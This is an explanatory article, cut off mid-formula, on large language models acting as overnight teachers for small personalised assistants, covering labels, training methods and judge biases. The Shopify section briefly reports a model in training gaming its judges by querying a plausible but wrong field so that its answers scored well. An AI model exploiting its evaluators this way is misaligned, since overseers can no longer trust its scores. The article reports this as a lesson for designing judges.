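# Large language models as offline teachers for small models that keep learning from one user

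## How the teaching loop works

Offline teaching fits a small language model to one person. The small model handles the person's requests during the day. At intervals, usually overnight, a much larger language model reads the log of those requests and judges whether the small model did the right thing each time. It then turns its judgements into training data for the next version of the small model. The large model never answers the user directly. Researchers have built the parts of this loop in several forms, mostly since 2025 and mostly with simulated users.

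### One evening and one night

For example, a user comes in and tells a home assistant to "make it cosy", and the assistant dims the living-room lights to 40%. Half a minute later, the user turns them back up to 70% without a word and sits down.

Home assistants have handled requests like this one poorly for years. *Sasha* (2023), a study of smart homes run by large language models, gives "make it cozy" as an example of a command that names a goal but no device. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) has a separate category for commands such as "I want to relax", where the right action depends on who is speaking. General knowledge alone can't determine whether this person means 40% or 70%.

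The assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes. Here the continuation is a short command to the lamp. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and models that run at home have far fewer. Lim and colleagues ran a model with three billion on a computer worth £200 to £300, and *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The small model in the loop is the student.

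The log for the evening contains the request, the state of the lamp, the student's command, and the manual change to 70% thirty seconds later. The request and the student's response to it make up one attempt, and the manual change is the user's reaction. Silence or a repeated request would also have counted as a reaction.

That night the large model, the teacher, receives these lines with a question like "the user said X, we did Y, was that good?" The simplest label it can give is a verdict, here a no. Since the log shows that the user left the lights at 70%, the teacher can also give a correction, which states what the student should have done. The judge is whatever decides whether an attempt was good. In this loop the judge is the teacher, but it could also be a fixed rule or the student itself.

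The corrected attempt, with "make it cosy" going in and 70% coming out, is now a lesson, and the student trains on it before morning. Training a finished model further on new examples goes by the name of fine-tuning. The software computes how probable the model currently makes the desired output, shifts the weights slightly so that it becomes more probable, and repeats. Doing this to every weight takes more memory and computing power than most uses can afford, as *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) points out. Personal systems therefore tend to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them, an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which trains one adapter per user to imitate that user's writing style, gives the formula:

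W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

W is one of the model's weight matrices and stays fixed. Training updates A and B, two thin matrices whose narrow dimension is r, and α scales what they add to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At r = 8, A and B together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Everything the system has learned about the user is stored in these thin matrices, and deleting them restores the original model.

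The next evening, "make it cosy" produces a brighter room. The lights may not reach 70% straight away, because one lesson changes the probabilities by a limited amount. "Make it nice in here" may also produce a brighter room, since the student uses the same weights for both requests. This spillover is the main attraction of training weights, but mistaken lessons spread in the same way. If the user had turned the lights up only to look for a dropped key, the student would be learning a preference for brighter rooms that the user doesn't have.

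The two published systems closest to this loop each lack part of it, either the large model's nightly teaching or the user's reactions. Kongsilp ran a student through 30 tasks a day, mostly online shopping for a simulated user, and trained its adapter every night for up to a year. The large model labelled data only once, before the runs began, to train a small judge that then read the reactions every night. In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used a large model (GPT-5.6-Luna) between sessions to repair the day's attempts and turn them into training data. Their test lasted four simulated days with one synthetic persona, and the large model checked whether the task got done, with no user reactions to read.

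### Why the teacher stays offline

The most obvious reason to keep the large model out of the live reply is speed. Someone who asks for the light to be turned on is waiting for it, and a model in a data centre adds a trip over the network. Sometimes there is no network. *Towards On-Device Personalization* (Zhong, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cars in regions without coverage. A judge that works outside the path of the reply can be slower. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs its judge as a separate service, so the judge can be a stronger model and vote several times on each action without the user noticing. That system trains while people are using it. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead holds back weight updates until the user is away, because swapping in new weights briefly interrupts service. Its scheduler looks for set sleeping hours,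 half an hour without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's calendar.

Offline teaching saves less money than it might seem to, because a teacher that judges every attempt runs about as often as it would if it answered the user itself. The savings have to come from elsewhere, such as skipping routine attempts, running the teacher when computing is cheaper, or calling it less once the student has become reliable. Training the student also adds a cost. Liu and colleagues report 12.3 GPU-hours a day for a student with four billion weights, which took about an hour and a half on eight data-centre processors. That fits easily into a night, but it is a lot of hardware for one persona. Kongsilp's setup was much smaller, with a smaller student, a rank-8 LoRA on the top eight layers and at most 40 training steps a night.

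Teaching offline does little to protect privacy unless the teacher runs on a machine that the user controls. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) list what a cloud-based home assistant can expose, including daily routines, personal preferences and the layout of devices. Uploading the log at midnight exposes much the same information in one file.

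Hindsight is different because it would still matter if the large model were free and instant. No model can know at eight in the evening that this user is about to dim the lights, but by two in the morning the log shows that they did. The teacher can learn from that record even if it understands cosiness no better than the student does. Wang and colleagues base their whole method on hindsight. They treat a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction and a passing software test as a sign of success, and they extract an instruction when a user writes "you should have checked the file first". Hindsight is limited to what the log records. If a user never notices that the back door stayed unlocked, the log will contain no reaction to it.

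### Four designs that are easy to confuse with it

Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training language models, distinguishes two senses of "distillation". In the technical sense, a student learns to match a teacher's full range of probabilities, while in everyday use the word means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. In both, the teacher supplies the answer. Huang and colleagues prepared a home assistant this way. GPT-4 generated household commands from a set of seed examples and listed the relevant devices for each, and the team fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight model on the result before installing it. A student trained like that learns what GPT-4 associates with the word "cosy", but it cannot learn to set a dimmer to 70%, because no dimmer appears in the data. Adding personal data narrows this gap without closing it. Zhong and colleagues send a user's past inputs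 and outputs to a cloud model, which writes similar examples to train the user's adapter, but the cloud model never evaluates the student's own actions.

A system can also drop the large model and let the student grade itself, which takes less compute and keeps the user's log local. Kongsilp tested this by giving the model that had done the shopping a list of its own steps and purchases, without the user's reaction, and having it decide whether the attempt was worth learning from. The self-judging students improved for a while and then got worse. A student that grades itself can approve its own mistakes. In the lamp example, a model whose weights favour 40% in the evening will still favour 40% when it grades itself at midnight. A separate teacher also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make the same ones as the student.

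Most commercial chatbots use a different method, in which many people rate answers and the developer trains one shared model on the pooled ratings. If most households like their cosy evenings at 40%, the shared model learns 40%, and a user who likes 70% has to keep correcting it. Training one adapter per person avoids this, but it also gives unusual behaviour more influence, because one odd evening is a noticeable share of a single user's data for that day and would barely change an average over a thousand raters.

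The most serious rival is a memory file. The system writes down that this user likes cosy evenings at 70%, looks the note up next time, and leaves the weights as they are. Lim and colleagues built a home assistant on this principle. It stores each action that the user confirmed or corrected, along with the date and a numerical summary of what the user meant. For a new request it retrieves up to ten similar past cases and gives each one a weight:

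w = S³ · e^(−0.1·t)

S is the similarity between the old request and the new one, and t is the age of the old case in days, so a case loses half its influence in about a week. The assistant switches a device on with a probability equal to the weighted share of past cases in which it was on. Suppose the lamp was on for an identical request yesterday and off for another two weeks ago. The weights are 0.90 and 0.25, and the probability of switching it on is 0.79. In repeated interactions, the assistant matched the user's preferences 88% of the time, against 52.5% for a version that put past preferences in the prompt. It handles only on and off, so it cannot distinguish a setting of 40% from one of 70%.

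For the lamp alone, a memory that can store numbers is probably the better tool, because it takes effect at once and the user can read it and delete entries. Changing the weights makes more sense when a preference is hard to put into a note, or when there are more notes than a small model can use. Zhong and colleagues argue that small models benefit little from personal history in a prompt. Liu and colleagues compared their training with two memory methods on the same four-billion-weight student. Their training scored 40.8 out of 100, and the memory methods scored 20.9 and 20.6. The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of weight training, because the score also rewards finishing the task in few steps, which the nightly sessions trained the student to do.

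The two approaches can also be combined. Xia and colleagues have a language model write a short instruction after failures, which takes effect immediately, and update the weights later. Their base model is far larger than a student model meant to run at home. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes two versions of one assistant, one with a text memory of at most 50 bullet points and the other with a separate LoRA adapter for each persona.

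### Where the pattern comes from

The teacher-student method comes from model compression. In 2006 Cristian Bucila and colleagues trained single small neural networks to imitate large ensembles, which are groups of models that pool their predictions. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) reports that the small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate, but that a perfect imitation also reproduces the original's mistakes. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name "distillation" for training on soft labels, the probabilities a teacher gives to every possible answer. From a soft label for a photograph of a BMW, a student can also learn that the car looks a little like a garbage truck and hardly at all like a carrot. The paper also notes that training can be slow and use enormous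 computing power, while a deployed model cannot. The nightly loop divides the work between teacher and student in the same way.

Learning from logs has a separate history, in which the important case is Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, described a system that searched anonymised logs offline every day for people who had rephrased a failed request. For example, someone says "play maj and dragons", gets an apology, and tries "play imagine dragons". The system learned to rewrite the first request as the second, and in live tests it cut the rate of defective requests by more than 30%. Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, later set out the general scheme of collecting feedback, interpreting it and learning from it. Their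 example, which resembles the earlier one of the dimmer, is a user who asks for "Fearless", stops the Pink Floyd song twice, and finally asks for the one by Taylor Swift. The 2019 system, however, pooled the behaviour of millions of customers rather than learning from one user. Its core was a Markov chain, a table of how likely one request is to follow another, and it changed the wording of requests but not the language-understanding models.

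Alexa's engineers lacked a general-purpose tool for interpreting users' reactions. Language models began to fill that gap in 2022, when Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some human ratings with a model's own. Lambert writes that language models became dependable judges with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and estimates that a judgement costs under a cent from a model and one to ten dollars or more from a person. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from those years that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but biased.

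## What the teacher sees and what labels it gives

A log can hold the request, the student's action, the user's reaction and what happened later. In the lamp example, a teacher that saw only the request and the action would probably approve, because 40% is an ordinary reading of "cosy". The user's manual change to 70% counts against the action, but what happened later can reverse the judgement again. If the lights stayed at 70% until bedtime, the user most likely wanted a brighter room. If they went back down to 40% two minutes later, the user probably needed more light only briefly, for example to find a dropped key.

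When a task takes many steps, the outcome often arrives long after the mistake that caused it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) therefore has a model (by default the student itself) read the whole episode and its result first. The model then writes a short diagnosis of each step, adds a better action if it can, and leaves the step blank if the record gives no basis for a diagnosis. Only the diagnoses go into training, so the student can learn, for example, that it made up someone's identity at step four, but it never sees details that were revealed at step seven.

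Keeping later facts from the teacher matters in the lamp example too. If the user turned the lights up to 70% because a friend dropped in unannounced, that was the right setting in hindsight, but the student could not have inferred it from the request.

### What hindsight adds

*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves an agent's recorded actions unchanged but rescores them using information about what happened next. In one example, a shopping agent clicks on a product. The ordinary view of the record ends with the click, and the hindsight view adds a line saying that the product page offers the colours Navy and Black. If the customer asked for green, the click now looks like a mistake.

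Amazon had already measured how much hindsight helps speech recognition. In *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems*, Tulsiani, Chan and colleagues (2024) built a teacher that transcribed each spoken request with access to what the user said shortly before and after it, while the student heard only the request. On requests that users went on to repeat or rephrase, the earlier turns cut the teacher's word errors by 5.08% compared with a recogniser without context, and the later turns cut them by 7.39%. Using both cut errors by 8.08%, and adding another training objective increased the reduction to 9.58%. Later turns probably helped more because people correct a request after it is misheard.

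The teacher then transcribed about 25,000 hours of recordings, and the student trained on the transcripts. The student's errors on the same kind of request fell by at most 3.06%, about a third of the teacher's gain. Over all test requests, the student kept between a fifth and a quarter of the teacher's gain. The teacher's advantage can't have come from size, since it had 200 million parameters and the student had a billion. Some of the gain is bound to be lost, because context can identify one mumbled word without revealing anything that helps with the next one.

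Context could also do harm. On home-automation requests, the fully trained teacher made 22.68% more errors than its baseline, and the team suspects that it relied too much on the surrounding conversation and too little on the words themselves. A teacher reading a household's log could similarly be misled by an unrelated reaction. The Amazon study also differs from the household case because it pooled recordings from many users and because transcription has a clearer right answer than cosiness does.

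Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply hindsight to written conversations. They run the same model twice over its own response, once with the conversation as it stood and once with the user's next message added. For each token, or piece of text, in the response, they compute

A = log [ p(token | conversation, next message) / p(token | conversation) ]

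where both probabilities also take the earlier tokens of the response into account. Suppose the student gave "40" a probability of 0.6, and gives it 0.1 once it has read that the user chose 70. A is then log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes "40" less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" get strongly negative values.

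If the user's next message is unrelated to the response, the values stay close to zero, so the student learns little from a change of subject. The values are sometimes slightly positive, though, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on may count as mildly satisfied. Polite reactions to a failure are a harder problem, which appears in the year-long simulations.

The method needs no separate teacher, but it is limited by how well the model can interpret users' reactions. An eight-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark after training on 14,000 real conversations from many users. A four-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on a test of general chat but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models get a less stable signal from follow-up messages, which is a reason to use a larger model to interpret the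 log. Their tests of adaptation to one person used simulated users.

### Six labels for one attempt

The teacher can turn the same evidence into several kinds of label. The table shows each kind for the lamp attempt, with invented probabilities.

| Label | Applied to the lamp attempt | What the student can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: good or bad | Bad | What the right setting was |
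| Graded score: a number for how good the attempt was | 0.7 out of 1 | Whether 40% was too dim or too bright |
| Preference: which of two attempts is better | 70% is better than 40% | Whether 80% would have been better still |
| Correction: what the student should have done | Set the lamp to 70% | Whether 65% or 75% would also have been fine |
| Full distribution: a probability for every possible output | 70%: 0.60; 65%: 0.15; 75%: 0.15; 40%: 0.02; all others: 0.08 | Whether the spread reflects this user or the teacher's general habits |
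| Abstention: no label | None | Anything, because the attempt doesn't become a lesson |

A verdict is the easiest label to get, since most reactions support one. Wang and colleagues have a judge vote +1, −1 or 0 and take the majority vote, and they ask for a correction only if the reaction contains one. "Thanks, looks good" supports only a verdict, while an error message that points to a line of code supports both a verdict and a correction. If the only label were "bad", the student would have to find the right setting by trial and error, with one attempt each evening.

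A graded score also records the size of the mistake. The 0.7 in the table is 1 minus the gap between 40% and 70%. The gap is known only because the user moved the dimmer, and the same movement supplies a preference and a correction. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses the equivalent case for writing assistants, in which a user edits a draft. Training directly on the edited text treats it as the desired answer, which is wrong if the user fixed only the worst sentence. A preference assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft. The amount of editing can serve as a graded score, with less editing scoring higher. None of the three labels was best in all conditions. With simulated users, a system that trained several models on different labels, and then favoured whichever needed the least editing, generally did better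 than any one of them.

The lamp has the same problem as the half-edited draft. If a user wants 80% brightness but stops turning the dimmer up at 70%, the change correctly shows that they prefer 70% to the earlier setting, but 70% is slightly wrong as a correction.

In longer outputs, it also helps to mark which passages are at fault. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had human annotators highlight the passages they disliked and explain why. A model rewrote those passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a preference between two nearly identical texts. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two whole answers or on complete rewrites.

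The full distribution carries the most information, and it suits logs of failures particularly well. As *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out, the student can train at the exact point where it wrote "40" without anyone treating "40" as correct. But *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges from nine providers and found that most of the providers don't expose the probabilities. A teacher that runs on the user's own machine doesn't have this restriction.

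Abstention is useful when the evidence is thin. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" because this reduces the number of verdicts it invents. If the log broke off right after the change to 70%, a teacher couldn't tell a preference from a dropped key and should abstain. But if a teacher abstains on every hard case, the student trains only on easy ones.

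### Relevance labels in Apple's App Store

Apple has tested an offline model judge on live traffic. The program that ranks App Store search results trains on clicks and downloads, which are plentiful, and on human ratings of how well an app fits a query, which are scarce. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce millions more of these ratings. The language model never handles a live search. It takes queries and apps from old search logs, reads the query and a description of the app, and assigns a graded relevance level. It doesn't see whether anyone downloaded the app.

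The team tested three versions of the judge against held-out human ratings, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A general model with three billion parameters scored 0.29, and one with 30 billion scored 0.38. After fine-tuning on human ratings, the three-billion model scored 0.80, a far larger improvement than the one from a tenfold increase in size. The teacher in a nightly loop would usually be a general model without such training. Whether it could judge by one person's standard is a question for later.

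The new labels barely improved the ranker's offline results. On a scale from 0 to 1, ranking quality at the top position rose from 0.867 to 0.868 by human ratings and from 0.646 to 0.652 by clicks and downloads. In a worldwide live test, the share of search sessions with at least one download rose by a statistically significant 0.24%, with gains in 89% of Apple's storefronts.

The largest improvements came on rare queries, for which the ranker has few clicks to learn from. Nearly everything one person asks a home assistant is rare in that sense, so the result is encouraging for the nightly loop. But the logs pool all App Store users, and the labels reflect what raters consider relevant to a query, so the ranker learned nothing from them about any individual.

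### Shopify's daily repair cycle

Shopify, an e-commerce platform with millions of merchants, runs a pipeline that is closer to the nightly loop. It retrains the model behind its GraphQL agent every day, partly on conversations that went wrong. The agent answers merchants' questions about their shops, such as which products are almost out of stock, by writing queries in GraphQL, a query language.

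The cycle starts when a language model judge scores conversations from production, using a guide that covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety. A panel of large reasoning models criticises each conversation that fails, and an arbiter merges the criticisms into one repair instruction. The system inserts this instruction just before the user's turn and reruns the conversation from there. The judge then scores the new version, which becomes training data if it passes and goes to human annotators if it fails again.

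A smaller model first trains to imitate the repaired conversations, including their reasoning. It then produces several answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards the ones the judge scores highest. (The next section explains how both kinds of training change the weights.) Each day's training covers the earlier conversations as well as the new ones, to limit forgetting.

The rerun is the most valuable part of this design, because it tests a correction before anything trains on it. A home assistant can't do the same, because nobody can run the evening again with the lights at 70% and see whether the user sits down. But Shopify's test is only as reliable as its judge. The same judge finds the failures, approves the repairs and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, so if it can't detect a fault, it misses it at all three steps.

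Shopify reports that the specialised model gives better answers than the large general models it used before. The agent handles up to 2,000 requests a minute. Shopify estimates that serving them would cost $27 million a year with a large general model and about $1 million with the fine-tuned one, a cut of 96%. These figures cover only serving, so a full comparison would add the cost of the judge, the panel, the annotators and the daily training. Those extra costs are bearable because all merchants share one model, which also means that a repair to one merchant's conversation changes the agent for all of them.

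Before relying on a judge, Shopify has two product experts score 25 random conversations independently. If they barely agree, the team rewrites the scoring guide, on the reasoning that a guide which confuses experts will confuse a model too. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Two raters who agree on 80% of cases, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that the judges for Sidekick, the company's assistant for merchants, started with a kappa of 0.02, barely better than chance. Repeated changes to their prompts raised it to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between human experts. The post harshly criticizes judges that amount to "Rate this 0-10".

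The model in training exploited gaps in even the calibrated judges. When a merchant asked for customers whose status was enabled, the model learned to search for customers with the tag "enabled", a plausible query that uses the wrong field. Shopify had to revise both the judges and its automatic syntax checks to catch this.

Another gap came from the logs, which contained no refusals. Shopify had trained a component of Sidekick to turn plain-English descriptions into customer lists, using tens of thousands of successful queries. Shopify doesn't record occupations, but when a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the component still wrote a query. It returned nobody, and the merchant would conclude that no doctors shopped there.

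To fix this, Shopify calibrated four large models as judges, using about 600 refusals labelled by human annotators. It accepted a label only if all four judges gave the same verdict with consistent reasons, and dropped the other cases. The component's pass rate was 0.798 with this filter and 0.762 when the team merged the two datasets without it.

### Biases of model judges

Some recent measurements fit well with the rule of thumb that AI ratings are consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far each judge's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. The departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also the most consistent judge in the study, with a repeat reliability of 0.992, so asking it again would mostly have produced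 the same mistake. This bias affects preferences in particular, since a verdict on a single attempt involves no order, and judging each pair in both orders exposes it.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's extra length and a judge's choice, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they used only one prompt template and warn against generalising. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when human raters considered two answers tied but a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Both findings can be true if length matters mainly when the answers are otherwise about equally good. Judges also differ, with GPT-4o-mini favouring long answers clearly more than the human raters did, and Qwen2.5-7B slightly less.

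Norman and colleagues also caution against quoting raw agreement. On MT-Bench, a common set of human preferences, their judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it, since 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure also excludes pairs that people called ties, where the judges probably did worst.

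Many models are biased when they judge their own writing, some in its favour and some against it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. They measured bias as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose comparable answers by others. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −0.229. Making judges compare answers on five separate qualities before deciding reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

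A teacher in the nightly loop judges the student's work rather than its own, but the two become more alike if the student trains on the teacher's corrections. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same large models judge them. In most pairings, each judge favoured the student trained on its own text. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, win rates under their own teacher were on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' figures. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was largest for the smallest students, which is a concern for a system built around a small model.

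The 23.6% fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the large models' preferences between answers instead of from text the models had written. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' work, so recognition doesn't explain the favouritism. Removing traces of the teacher's style and formatting reduced the effect, which was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing. A dimmer command leaves little room for style, but a student that drafts emails could pick up its teacher's phrasing from the corrections and get better verdicts for it, without the user liking the emails any more than before.

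## How labels change the small model

A label affects the student only when training uses it to change the student's weights, and some training methods use much more of the label than others. For example, suppose the lamp has only three settings and, for "make it cosy", the student gives 40% brightness a probability of 0.6, 55% a probability of 0.3 and 70% a probability of 0.1. The student chooses 40%, and the user turns the lamp up to 70%.

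### Four ways to train on one attempt

Fine-tuning on lessons is the simplest method. Its loss, the number that training tries to make smaller, is

L = −log p(output in the lesson | request)

A language model derives its probabilities from scores, one for each possible output. A training step raises the score of the desired output and lowers every other score in proportion to how probable that output was. With the correction as the lesson, 70% climbs from 0.10 to 0.31 in a single step. (The step in this example is far larger than a real one, to make the changes visible.)

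If the teacher gives only verdicts, fine-tuning can use only the attempts that passed. A failed attempt comes with no desired output, so the student would learn nothing from this evening. If the judge had passed the attempt by mistake, fine-tuning would have trained the student to output 40%, raising the probability of that output from 0.60 to 0.74.

Preference training uses the pair, 70% over 40%. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, as Wang and colleagues note, does away with a separate model for predicting rewards. Its loss is

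L = −log σ( β · [ log(p(70%) / p₀(70%)) − log(p(40%) / p₀(40%)) ] )

Here p₀ is the student's probability before this training began, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The developer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the student closer to its starting point. The first step raises the score of 70%, lowers that of 40% by the same amount and leaves that of 55% unchanged. The probability of 55% still rises, because the three probabilities must add up to 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can also shrink while both settings become less probable, as long as 40% falls faster. The student could then come to favour a setting that nobody had compared with another.

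Reinforcement learning can use the bare verdict. The student acts, the verdict supplies a reward such as +1 or −1, and training makes the action more or less probable. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the student answers the same request several times. Each answer then gets an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of its push:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

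If four answers receive rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +1, each failure has an advantage of −0.58 and the success has an advantage of +1.73. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

A household gives the student only one attempt per request, so the attempt's score always equals the average and the comparison gives no signal. Wang and colleagues therefore use the verdict as the advantage. After a bad verdict on the lamp, the probability of the 40% setting drops from 0.60 to 0.44, but nearly all of the lost probability goes to 55%, the student's second most likely setting. The probability of 70% rises by only 0.02. Learning by trial and error would be slow, since the student would choose 70% only about one evening in eight.

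Distillation needs the most informative label, a probability for every output. If q is the teacher's probability and p the student's, the loss is

L = −Σ q · log p

summed over all outputs, and each score moves by the difference between q and p. Suppose the teacher gives the three settings probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The first step moves 70% less than fine-tuning does, but the push fades as the student approaches the teacher's probabilities. Repeated fine-tuning on "70%" would keep pushing until the student was almost certain, even if the user would sometimes have been happy with 55%.

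The table gives the student's probabilities after one step of the same size with each method.

| Training method | Label | 40% | 55% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning | Correction: 70% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| DPO, with β = 1 | Preference: 70% over 40% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning | Verdict: bad | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Distillation | Full distribution | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

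### Why the teacher should label the student's own attempts

A teacher could create training examples without a log by carrying out household tasks itself and having the student copy what it does. This is distillation in the usual sense. Copying is riskier when a task has many steps, because each action changes the situation the student faces next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse a learner that copies an expert. In the situations that the expert gets into, the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. After its first mistake it may reach a situation that the expert never entered, with no example to copy, and every later step can go wrong too. There are T chances to make the first mistake and up to T steps to lose after it, so the expected number of extra mistakes can grow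 as

ε · T · T = εT²

For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, this upper bound is 25. Even a learner that got every step wrong after its first mistake would average about 11 mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert says what it would have done in each situation that the learner reached. The learner then trains on these answers together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly

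u · ε · T

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give 0.5 instead of 25. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on handwriting recognition, Super Mario Bros. and a racing game.

A nightly log records the student's own attempts, so a teacher that corrects every step in it does roughly what DAgger requires. The two formulas give the same bound for a single lamp command, where T is 1, but they can differ widely for an online shopping task, which can take dozens of steps. The benefit also depends on u, which is small when a mistake is easy to correct, such as a wrong dimmer setting. But if the student emails the wrong person at step three, no expert can take the message back. In the worst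 case, u is as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

The gap between 25 and 0.5 is probably too wide for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the total error from copying can also grow in proportion to T if training uses the logarithmic loss and one set of weights for all steps, as language models do. The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner's network can represent the expert exactly. Under those conditions, having the expert label the learner's own situations brings no general advantage. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the length-adjusted scores for copying got no worse as episodes grew longer.

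The second assumption is doubtful here, because a student with one or three billion weights can't match a large teacher in everything. Foster and colleagues themselves think that interactive labelling probably helps in practice, in ways that current theory is too coarse to explain. A simpler reason to use the student's own attempts in the nightly loop is that the user reacted only to those.

### What a verdict leaves out

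DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's action for every situation the student reaches. A "bad" label only rules out one action. That is enough to identify the right action for a lamp that can only be on or off, but it leaves 99 candidates for a dimmer with 100 settings. A "good" label identifies a right action, but only one the student has already found. A dataset of accepted attempts therefore lacks the correct actions that DAgger would supply for situations where the student fails, so the student's error rate in those situations can stay high no matter how many nights the loop runs.

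With corrections, most of the argument applies again. But the formula still measures the student against the expert, which in this loop is the teacher. If the teacher's labels wrongly put this user's preference at 40%, DAgger will reliably produce a student that sets 40%.

Long tasks add another problem because a single verdict at the end has to cover every step. When training general agents, Wang and colleagues supplemented the final result with a verdict on each step. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents that call software tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

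As with the friend who dropped in unannounced, a correction can also rest on facts that the student never had. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, split the uncertainty about whether an action will succeed into two terms:

Var(y | s, a) = E[Var(y | s, a, c)] + Var(E[y | s, a, c])

Here y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, s is the situation, a is the action and c is the information available only to the judge. Suppose 40% is right on the seven evenings in ten that the user spends alone and wrong on the three when friends come round. The variance of y is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and all of it comes from the last term. A teacher with a log that shows when friends are there will label every evening correctly, but a student without that information will still get three evenings in ten wrong, whichever method it trains with.

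Zhang and colleagues have the student predict, before the verdict arrives, whether its attempt will succeed. If the prediction is wrong, the attempt counts double in training. By the end of training on science questions, 23.9% of the attempts that the student predicted would succeed had failed, compared with 34.2% without the extra weight and 33.3% with extra weight on random attempts. Accuracy barely improved, averaging 64.0% with the method and 63.0% without it, while random weighting reached 65.4%. The method seems to improve the student's predictions of its own success more than its answers. That could still be useful in a home, because an assistant that predicts it will fail could ask the user first.

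### Training on the user's next message

The log-ratio of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which compares the student's probabilities with and without the user's next message, can also serve as a form of distillation. Training then moves the ordinary probabilities towards the hindsight ones, and the loss is

L = Σ KL( p(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ p(· | x, o, earlier tokens) )

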